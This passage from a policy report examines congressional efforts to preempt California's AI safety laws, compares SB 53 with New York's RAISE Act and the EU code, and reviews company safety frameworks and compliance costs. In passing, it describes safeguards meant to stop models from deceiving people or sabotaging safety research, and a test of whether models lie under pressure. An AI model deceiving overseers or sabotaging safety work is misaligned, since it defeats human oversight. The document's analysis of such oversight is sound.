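House Republicans put the moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax cuts and spending changes. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The House passed the package 215 to 214 on 22 May 2025.

The moratorium had three main exceptions:

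- laws meant to remove obstacles to AI or speed up permits for it;
- general laws that treated AI like comparable technology;
- laws that made a violation a crime.

None of these would have preserved the California laws, because those laws apply specifically to AI and their penalties are civil. California could have kept some of its rules by making violations crimes, which is an odd incentive for a measure meant to reduce the burden on companies.

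The moratorium would also have stopped states from enforcing frontier safety laws that they had not yet passed, including SB 53. Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a Michigan bill as the three most significant recent state bills on frontier risks. All three would have made major developers publish their safety protocols.

Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Everything in a reconciliation bill has to affect the federal budget, and a ban on state laws does not obviously do that. Cruz therefore made the moratorium a condition of broadband funding. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new BEAD money would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, argued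 that the wording also threatened the program's original $42.45 billion, which Cruz denied.

According to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, the moratorium would have blocked most AI laws in any state it applied to. But under Cruz's version, a state could keep its laws by turning down the money. If Congress had divided the $500 million in the same proportions as the original program, California's share would have been about $22 million. The state could easily have given that up, so the dispute over the $42.45 billion mattered much more.

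The five-year moratorium that Blackburn negotiated with Cruz would have exempted state laws on subjects such as child safety, unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A chatbot company could have argued that a child safety law cost too much to follow and so was not exempt.

Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. She and Cantwell sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium from the package, and the Senate passed it 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it. Once the compromise had collapsed, supporters of the moratorium had little to gain by voting to keep it, and even Cruz, who had proposed it, voted to remove it. The vote therefore overstates how many senators opposed overriding state laws.

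### The defense bills

Congress passes a defense bill every year, so lawmakers try to attach provisions to it that might fail alone. In November 2025 House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republicans were considering using the bill to override state AI laws. They did not publish an agreed text, so it is unclear how long the override would have lasted or what federal duties, if any, it would have imposed. Members of both parties objected, and negotiators released a final bill without it on 7 December. Trump signed his executive order four days later.

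The 2026 defense bill does not appear to override state AI laws either. Broadband Breakfast does not mention it among the year's main federal attempts to do so. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress was still working on the bill in early December, so negotiators could yet add an override.

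### The White House recommendations

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the legislative recommendations that the December 2025 order had called for. It asked Congress to stop states from:

- regulating how companies develop AI;
- penalizing developers when somebody else uses their models unlawfully;
- unduly burdening people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it.

States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. They would also keep their zoning powers over data centers and control of their own governments' use of AI. The White House did not propose an end date for the override.

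SB 53 and AB 2013 would probably have counted as regulating AI development, and the White House proposed no comparable federal duties to replace theirs. It also opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules. SB 243 was more likely to survive because it concerns how people use chatbots, although the child safety exception less clearly covers its rules for adults.

Congress still had to turn the recommendations into a bill. When the first major bipartisan draft appeared in June, the White House remained skeptical of strict duties for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Trump had just signed another executive order, which set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported.

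### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan's draft of 4 June would, for three years, have overridden state laws on AI development. It would not have overridden laws on the use of AI, general laws, or lawsuits under the common law (rules that judges have developed, such as most injury law).

The office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan said the draft would "federalize" SB 53 and "preempt" AB 2013, but Roll Call pointed out that the draft itself made no such distinction. Both laws would have stopped applying, but only SB 53 had a close federal replacement. In place of AB 2013, the draft offered a pilot program to design a template for documenting models and their data. The draft would also have displaced part of SB 942, California's law on marking AI-generated content. Trahan's office said voluntary federal standards would replace that part.

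The federal duties were stricter than SB 53 in several ways. Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire a licensed auditor. Fines could reach $1 million a day, while SB 53 allows $1 million per violation. The whistleblower rules covered contractors as well as employees, and a worker who won a retaliation case could get double back pay, according to a summary from Obernolte's office.

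The federal AI testing office, CAISI, would have administered these rules with a budget of up to $100 million a year, compared with about $15 million now. The $100 million was an authorization, which only sets a limit on spending, so Congress would have had to approve the money in a separate vote.

The 269-page draft covered much more than safety. For instance, an employer giving notice of a mass layoff would have had to disclose whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate how many of the job losses it had caused.

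Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would displace so many state laws. Obernolte and Trahan never formally introduced the draft. They spent seven weeks rewriting it, then presented a shorter bill.

### The FRONTIER Act

The new bill is H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with the Science Committee also responsible for parts of it.

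The override covers disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. According to U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), states could still:

- enforce general laws that do not target AI developers;
- regulate businesses and people that deploy or use AI, as long as this puts no duties on developers about training, evaluating or releasing models;
- protect minors from harms that arise from AI;
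- decide how their own governments buy and use AI.

Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, opposed the June draft because it would have stopped states from passing even light transparency rules. The group endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors limited the override to catastrophic risk, according to a statement from Trahan's office reproduced by Capitol Releases.

Developers' duties would depend on their size:

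| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and get an independent audit every year |
| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also hire a licensed organization to assess whether catastrophic risks are acceptable |

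The licensed organization would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. SB 53 has no such test and lets companies choose their own risk thresholds. However, the federal test would not set a maximum risk, so an auditor that expected a model to cure several diseases could accept a considerable chance of catastrophe. Two honest auditors could easily disagree, because the benefits and risks of a new model are hard to estimate.

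The bill would also let the secretary of commerce stop a company from developing, releasing or using a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. California has no such power under SB 53. If the secretary served a temporary order on 1 March, the company would have until 11 March to request a hearing and would get a decision within 30 days of its request. The temporary order would expire by 15 April unless the secretary replaced it with a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed.

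The company would have to wait for a final order before going to court, except to raise constitutional claims, so a model could be out of use for about six weeks without a judge reviewing the decision. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violations could lead to prison. The bill would also prevent the president and all other federal officials from blocking a model over an imminent catastrophic risk in any other way.

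Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill still lets developers decide whether to release dangerous models. This is mostly right, since companies would not need approval before a release. The secretary could block one, but only after finding that the danger was already present or impending.

State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and help enforce the federal rules. But under the rules for the largest developers, a state's lawsuit would pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violations. If the federal case ended in a binding settlement, even a lenient one, California probably could not continue its own. The Justice Department could therefore protect a company from state enforcement by suing it first and asking for little.

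The override also appears to start before some of the duties meant to replace state law. Large developers would have a year after the bill became law to publish a federal safety framework, but the bill sets no delay for the override. If Trump signed it on 1 March 2027, California could probably no longer enforce SB 53's framework rules from that day, while the federal duty would begin on 1 March 2028. During that year, a developer could weaken or ignore its framework without breaking either law. Congress could fix this by starting the override when the federal duties start.

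### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) described the catastrophic-risk bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating as the most likely route to AI safety legislation in 2026. But Gold also reported that Cantwell had raised concerns about the bill in September.

The senators disagreed about who should test models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, according to Stan. The talks had also moved slowly in the Commerce Committee, where Cruz canceled a session to consider AI safety legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

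The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September, and the reports did not explain which state laws it would override or for how long. The federal duties would apply to the most advanced models, and Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. If the bill overrode state laws for every developer, smaller developers might be freed from state duties without becoming subject to federal ones.

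In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require outside evaluators to have a license, and the government would have to prove to a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could act first and defend the decision later. Anthropic's approach protects companies better against a mistaken or politically motivated order, but a hearing could take too long if a model was about to cause serious harm.

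Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 a year earlier, so an override broader than it intended would have been awkward.

### The November proposals

When Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, she said in a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that it would give developers "a single, clear national standard." On 19 November she called instead for a federal floor, which would let California keep SB 53 and pass a stricter version later.

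On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. It would also give the government emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling." Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

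Maloy's support shows that at least one Republican will accept federal duties without a broad override of state laws. But the sponsors were still asking experts to comment on the bill's text. An outline can propose a federal minimum without specifying how courts should decide which state laws are stricter, but the final text would have to specify this.

### Why Congress cannot simply order states to stop

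Congress can override state laws by regulating companies or giving them rights, but it cannot give orders to state legislatures. The Supreme Court applied this rule, known as the anticommandeering doctrine, in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). A 1992 federal law had barred states from authorizing sports betting. New Jersey wanted to allow it, and the Court struck down the federal law because it controlled what state legislatures could enact. Congress could have banned sports betting directly, but it could not make New Jersey keep its own ban.

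The Court said that a valid override must rest on one of Congress's constitutional powers and regulate private parties, not states. The clause's effect matters more than its wording. The airline statute, for example, is worded as a ban on state laws about fares, but the Court explained in *Murphy* that it is valid because in effect it gives airlines a right to set their own fares, subject only to certain federal limits.

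The 2025 moratorium was harder to classify. Supporters could say that it gave AI companies a right to operate without state AI rules, much as airlines have a right to set fares. Opponents could reply that it created no federal rules for those companies and only told states what not to do. The supporters probably had the better argument, since the moratorium protected private companies from regulation. Congress has also banned state taxes on internet access since 1998 without putting a federal tax in their place.

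The moratorium would have been more vulnerable where it affected how states run their own governments. A federal ban on enforcing SB 524, California's law on AI-written police reports, would mostly have controlled how California manages its police and would have given private companies few rights. The White House recommendations and the FRONTIER Act avoid this problem by leaving states free to govern their own use of AI.

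The FRONTIER Act is easier to defend constitutionally than the moratorium because it regulates developers directly and lets state attorneys general decide whether to take part. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local police run background checks on gun buyers. By the same reasoning, Congress could not require California's Office of Emergency Services to process federal incident reports.

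Cruz's version of the moratorium, which was tied to broadband funding, avoided the anticommandeering problem in another way, because a state could keep its laws by refusing the money. It would still have been subject to the limits on the conditions Congress can attach to federal funds.

### What Larkspur would still have to do

Larkspur, the imaginary San Francisco company, earned $2 billion in 2025 and runs a companion chatbot on its own frontier model. Suppose it has also spent $1.5 billion on AI over the past three years, which would make it a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but not a very large one. The table shows which of its California duties would probably still apply under each proposal.

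| Larkspur's duty in California | House moratorium (2025) | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: publish and follow a safety framework | Suspended | Displaced | Displaced | Stays if stricter |
| SB 53: report incidents and internal risks to the state | Suspended | Displaced | Displaced | Stays if stricter |
| SB 53: publish a new model's languages and intended uses | Suspended | Displaced | Unclear | Stays if stricter |
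| SB 53: protect whistleblowers | Unclear | Unclear | Stays | Stays |
| AB 2013: publish training data summaries | Suspended | Displaced | Probably stays | Stays |
| SB 243: disclose that the chatbot is AI | Suspended | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| SB 243: maintain a self-harm protocol | Suspended | Probably stays | Stays | Stays |
| SB 243: report crisis referrals, from July 2027 | Suspended | Stays | Unclear | Stays |
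| SB 243 and Adam's Law: limit sexual content for children | Suspended | Unclear | Stays | Stays |

The moratorium would have suspended almost all of the state laws for ten years without imposing any federal duties on Larkspur in their place. The June draft would have displaced SB 53 and AB 2013 for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) was published the day after the draft's release and describes a text that Congress could still change, so the entries for the draft are partly guesses about how courts would have read it.

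The FRONTIER Act could leave part of SB 53's transparency report requirement in force. The bill would override requirements to disclose a model's characteristics only if the disclosures relate to catastrophic risk. Larkspur's risk assessments clearly do, but a list of the languages its model supports probably does not. This would matter little in practice, because the federal transparency reports cover similar information.

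The whistleblower protections would survive but cover less. Larkspur's safety staff could still report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They could also report violations of SB 53, but most of the duties Larkspur might violate would no longer apply. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors list no federal whistleblower protections in their summary of the bill, although the June draft had them.

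The June draft would have required Larkspur to hire a licensed auditor to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. The FRONTIER Act would require an independent audit every year, but the auditor would only check whether Larkspur followed its own framework. Both proposals have higher potential fines than California's SB 53. If Larkspur reported an incident 20 days late, SB 53 would allow a penalty of up to $1 million, while either federal proposal could allow about $20 million.

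Most of Larkspur's new work in California in 2027 will come from the chatbot, including age checks and risk assessments for children. The FRONTIER Act would give Larkspur one set of frontier safety rules but leave those chatbot duties in place, so the company would still have to do most of the work that state laws are about to add.

### After the midterms

All of these proposals will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Obernolte and Trahan would then have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act, and the new House would refer it to committees again. Until that date, the defense bill is one of the few ways left for Republicans to pass an override while they control both chambers.

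Democrats will chair every House and Senate committee in the new Congress. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. She helped remove the 2025 moratorium and has criticized the Senate talks, so a bill with a broad override would be harder to get through the committee. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would normally be first in line to replace its Republican chair, Brett Guthrie.

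A committee chair decides which bills get a hearing and a vote. Cruz used that power when he canceled the committee session in the summer, and he will lose it in January. After that, he can still block attempts to pass a bill by unanimous consent, as he did with Warner's.

Democrats will also need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Democrats will have fewer than that. A federal minimum that let California keep stricter rules would suit many Democrats, but Trump has asked for a single federal standard and might veto such a bill. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

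*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. That is plausible, because each party can now block the other's preferred bill. Republicans will probably have to accept federal safety duties to displace SB 53, and Democrats may have to give up some state laws to get those duties.

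## What state rules cost companies and how companies responded

The best-known cost estimates for state AI rules do not cover California's four main AI laws. Large developers responded to SB 53 mostly by adapting safety policies they already had, so the law has probably cost them little. Their experience is a much weaker guide to the costs for small companies, most of which are not subject to SB 53.

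### National estimates

The largest estimate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) puts the federal government's gain from overriding state AI laws at about $600 billion over ten years. Most of this, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue. CCIA took a projection that AI would raise US output by 1.5% by 2035 and assumed the government would collect 17.3% of the added output in taxes.

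This method credits the whole projected gain from AI to preemption. It implies that AI would add nothing to the economy if state laws stayed in force, although CCIA also reports that AI already makes the workers who use it 15% more productive. If state laws held back a tenth of the gain, the same method would give $56 billion. The other $39 billion is savings on federal contracts, which CCIA calculates by assuming that uniform rules would increase contractors' use of AI by 20%. It gives no evidence for that increase.

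The Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank, projected that Colorado's 2024 AI Act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030, partly by lowering productivity by 1%. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, report that the same fall in productivity nationwide could mean up to 713,000 fewer jobs and $53.7 billion less output. The two output figures are hard to reconcile, because the US economy is about fifty times the size of Colorado's but the projected national loss is less than eight times as large.

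Colorado replaced the act before it took effect, so nobody can check the projection against what happened. The projection would also be a poor guide to California's costs, because SB 53, AB 2013 and SB 243 impose no duty like the original act's duty to prevent discrimination.

Supporters of preemption also cite the number of state bills, most of which fail. By CCIA's count, legislators introduced 1,134 bills to regulate AI in 2025 and enacted 131. The count uses data from July 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 243, and lists only three new laws out of 56 bills in California. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) cites a Stanford count of 150 laws for 2025 and reports that more than 1,500 bills were under consideration in June 2026.

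### Estimates for California and New York

Crenshaw and Richards also warn that California's rules will cost a small business in the state nearly $16,000 a year. That figure covers privacy, cybersecurity and automated-decision rules from the state's privacy regulator, not the four main AI laws. They suggest that 29.2 million small businesses in other states would also face significant costs if they wanted to sell in California, and give a coffee shop as an example. But an economic assessment commissioned by California counted only 52,326 businesses covered by the privacy act behind these rules. The act mainly covers companies with large revenues or personal data on many Californians, so it would apply to very few coffee shops.

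Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, a critique published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gives the state's figures for the 2024 proposal of these rules:

| Rule | First-year cost to all businesses | Annual cost after that |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion | $308–615 million |
| Automated decisions | $835 million | $125–250 million |
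| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369 million | No estimate |
| Privacy risk assessments | $207 million | $31–62 million |

The rules on automated decisions account for only about a quarter of the first-year total of $3.4 billion. After talking to people in industry, the state's economists estimated that the risk assessments would take each company 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. They did not know how many companies would need an assessment, so they averaged three scenarios, in which a quarter, half or all of the covered businesses needed one.

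Rinehart objects to the averaging and prefers to assume that every business must comply, which would raise the first-year cost of risk assessments from $207 million to $354 million. That is probably too high, because the rule applies only to businesses whose use of personal data poses a significant privacy risk. Rinehart is more convincing about wages, because a small company without a compliance officer would have to hire a consultant, who might charge almost three times as much per hour.

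The closest thing to an estimate of the work SB 53 requires is one for New York's similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart asked several AI models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year.

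These are guesses by chatbots, and they can differ widely. When Rinehart tried the method on California's privacy risk assessments, ChatGPT's lowest first-year answer was 90 hours and the highest answer from Claude and Grok was 580. The New York bill was also stricter than SB 53 at the time, because it required regular outside audits and banned the release of unreasonably risky models.

Even the highest estimate, 2,810 hours, would cost only about $1.1 million at the $395 an hour Rinehart quotes for an outside software engineer. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on an earlier draft of the bill, estimates that training a single model at the computing threshold costs tens of millions of dollars. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, only five to eight companies have to meet the act's heavier duties. If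 eight companies each spent $1.1 million, the total would be under $9 million a year.

The hours do not include the cost of safety tests or any product delays. SB 53 does not require a particular test or a waiting period, but a company that promises extensive testing in its framework has to pay for it.

### One document for California, New York and Europe

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. The amended act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, copies many of SB 53's definitions and duties. It no longer requires audits or prohibits unreasonably risky releases.

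Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The table compares the three sets of rules as they apply to a large developer. Its New York entries come from Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| Duty | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Models with "systemic risk", generally over 10^25 operations |
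| Safety framework | Publish it | Publish it | Give it to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary if needed |
| Risks it must cover | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk, with the same definition | A wider set, including harmful manipulation |
| Report on a new model | Publish by release | Publish by release | Send to the AI Office |
| Private updates on risk | Every three months, on internal use | Every three months, on internal use | Updated model reports, generally every six months for the most capable models |
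| Serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No specific rule | Yes |
| Statement of ownership, and a fee | No | Yes, with a new statement at least every two years | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
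| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |

One document can meet most of the framework requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its published framework under SB 53 and as the public summary that the EU code calls for. It does not mention New York's RAISE Act, but New York copied that law's framework requirements from California, so OpenAI would probably need to change little. A smaller developer could start from a free template that draws on both the EU code and SB 53, published by METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR warns that following the template may not be enough to comply with either one, or to make a model acceptably safe.

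Incident reports take more care because the deadlines differ. New York requires a report within 72 hours after a developer discovers a reportable incident, while California allows 15 days. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* suggests that companies may design their procedures around New York's deadline. They could then send both states the same report, although engineers may not know what went wrong after three days and might have to correct the report later. Both states can also accept a federal reporting standard in place of their own, but New York would still require a copy of each federal report.

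Other duties apply in only one state. New York will require developers to file ownership statements and help pay for their regulator, and California requires them to give employees an anonymous channel. These duties add work, but none conflicts with the other state's law.

This is good evidence against the claim that every new state law adds a completely different set of rules. The Carnegie Endowment describes the RAISE Act as harmonizing with existing rules, and IAPP's *The new frontier* calls New York's change of course a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect." But New York's legislators chose to follow California, and other states don't have to. Illinois, for example, already requires outside audits. Cooley also notes that New York's new AI office can write more rules, including reporting requirements, so New York's requirements could diverge from California's without another vote by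 the legislature.

When Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers agreed to follow the EU code in August 2025, the RAISE Act's sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, argued that this disproved claims that companies could not follow rules like theirs (New York State Senate, *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, 2025). The agreement shows that such rules are feasible for those companies, but the rules could still be expensive, because a company might accept a considerable cost to keep selling in Europe.

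### The frameworks companies published

Many developers had safety policies long before SB 53 took effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including all five in this table:

| Company | Recent framework | Change from earlier policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, 19 December 2025 | New legal document; the older Responsible Scaling Policy stays voluntary |
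| xAI | Frontier AI Framework, 30 December 2025, replaced on 30 June 2026 | The replacement follows the EU code more closely |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 | Expands how Meta evaluates weapons, cyberattack and loss-of-control risks |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | New legal document; the older Preparedness Framework continues alongside it |
| Google | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, with four versions by September 2026 | Continues a policy that began before SB 53 |

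Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic wrote that much of its new framework reflected practices it had followed for years, and that the law formalized what "responsible labs already voluntarily follow." Its earlier policies support this account, although Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and so had a reason to describe the law as easy to follow.

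Anthropic and OpenAI now each have one document for regulators and another for their voluntary commitments. Separating them has a legal advantage, because SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its published frontier AI framework. A company can put its firmest promises in the voluntary document and use more flexible language in the one for regulators. California could still act if the company made materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a misleading statement is harder to prove than a broken promise.

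OpenAI's legal framework is flexible. It describes three levels of dangerous capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but does not say which safeguards each level requires. OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risks exceed "acceptable risk levels," which it defines itself. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

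xAI's framework became harder to check. In the December version, xAI (2025) set two numerical limits for releasing a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The second limit was very lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. But outsiders could at least run MASK themselves and see whether xAI had kept its word.

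The June version by xAI (2026) gives neither number. Under it, xAI decides whether a risk is acceptable through "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence." The document is more thorough in other ways, with a section on responding to incidents and a security goal that covers state-sponsored hackers. SB 53 gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises, but xAI may instead have been following the EU code, whose terms the document uses throughout.

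How SB 53 affected Google and Meta is less clear. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* reports that an internal body must approve a written safety case before Google DeepMind can release a model widely, and that the company admits some of its monitoring tools are unfinished. CalcSnippets' *Meta’s Advanced AI Scaling Framework Is a Sign* reports that Meta published its new framework with a safety report on its Muse Spark model. Meta had already written in an earlier framework that it expected to update that document.

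### How outsiders judged the frameworks

Outside reviewers have mostly graded the quality of companies' frameworks rather than their compliance with SB 53. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) scored twelve companies on how well they manage risk. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would score 51%, almost three times the median. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) ranked Anthropic first overall, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A company could get a poor grade from either and still comply with SB 53, because the act leaves most of a framework's content to the company.

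*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) bears more directly on SB 53's rule that developers must justify material changes to their frameworks within 30 days. Zhu compared successive versions of companies' frameworks and checked whether a reader could learn from each company's own explanation what had changed. If a company dropped a promise to use outside testers and announced only that it had "updated its approach to evaluation," for example, Zhu would count the change as partly disclosed, because the announcement names the subject but not what happened.

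Companies did not fully disclose 64% of material changes, and they did not mention 30% even in general terms. Three quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies did not disclose, or only partly disclosed, 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened a commitment.

These results are rough. An AI model did the first round of classification, Zhu reviewed part of it, and no other person classified the changes independently. The study also includes revisions from before 2026, when SB 53 did not yet require an explanation. But Zhu identifies a real gap in the law, which requires a company to justify a change to its framework but not to list what it changed. Requiring a list would cost companies very little, since ordinary software can compare two versions of a document.

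Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of changes to its voluntary policy, but it has been less open with its SB 53 framework, which had gone through four versions by July 2026. A changelog describes each version, but Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the first three from its website, so readers could not check the descriptions. xAI published no explanation for any of the revisions in Zhu's collection. It dropped its numerical limits in June 2026. If that was a material change, SB 53 required xAI to publish a justification by the end of July.

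### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project claimed that the framework required safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place.

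OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. According to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy," the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it relied on indirect tests for autonomy because it had no definitive one.

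The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also disputed that the wording was ambiguous.

OpenAI's interpretation might be right, but the company explained it in the safety report that came out with the model, too late for anyone to object before the release. SB 53 would have let the company amend its framework first, as long as it published the change and a justification. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is."

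The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Either way, the dispute gives other companies a reason to write less specific frameworks. The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had tied particular safeguards to a particular level of risk. OpenAI's May 2026 legal framework does not, so a similar complaint would be harder to make under it.

### Training data summaries

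The summaries companies have published under AB 2013 vary widely in quality. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) found that OpenAI's and Google's summaries were brief and vague and that Anthropic's was the most detailed. xAI posted a general summary while challenging the law in court.

The short summaries probably cost companies little to write, but they give readers little information. Shen and colleagues point out that AB 2013 requires a company to disclose whether its datasets include personal information, but a person can't learn from that disclosure whether the company used theirs. To find out, people would need some way to search the data.

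The summaries are also hard to check. A model may have learned from a book without being able to repeat it, so outsiders usually cannot find a missing source by questioning the model. Shen and colleagues expect that complaints may have to come from people with inside knowledge, such as data suppliers. A company that leaves something out therefore runs a fairly small risk of being caught, unlike one that posts no summary.

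### Why lawyers said to keep complying

After the December 2025 order, law firms told their clients to keep following state laws. Cooley advised in March 2026 that SB 53 would remain in force "until Congress or courts act." In July, National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) still advised companies to check whether the act covered them and to start building the internal procedures it requires.

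The penalties support this advice. A developer with revenue of $600 million might ignore SB 53 for a year, betting that Congress will override it. If it published no framework, released one model without a transparency report, and withheld four quarterly summaries of its internal risk assessments, a court could count six violations, for a maximum penalty of $6 million. Complying might cost $1.1 million, using the highest of Rinehart's figures. Ignoring the law would save money on average only if the chance of paying the full penalty were below about 18%.

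A court could impose much less than the maximum penalty, which might make noncompliance look like a better bet. But a company has to publish its framework on its website, so a missing one is easy to notice. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* also warns that a company could lose goodwill over a violation. And if Congress overrode SB 53 in 2027, the company might still owe penalties for 2026, depending on how Congress wrote the override.

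Complying also wastes less effort than it seems to, even for a company that expects a federal override, because New York and the EU require much of the same work and the FRONTIER Act would too. Injured users can sue under SB 243, which gives companies another reason to comply with that law. The Justice Department could challenge it in court, but could not stop a family from filing a claim in the meantime.

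Penalties explain less about why the largest developers comply. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in $1 million roughly every ten minutes. These developers probably comply because they had already done most of the required work, and because customers, employees and other governments would notice if they stopped.

### Small firms and newer laws

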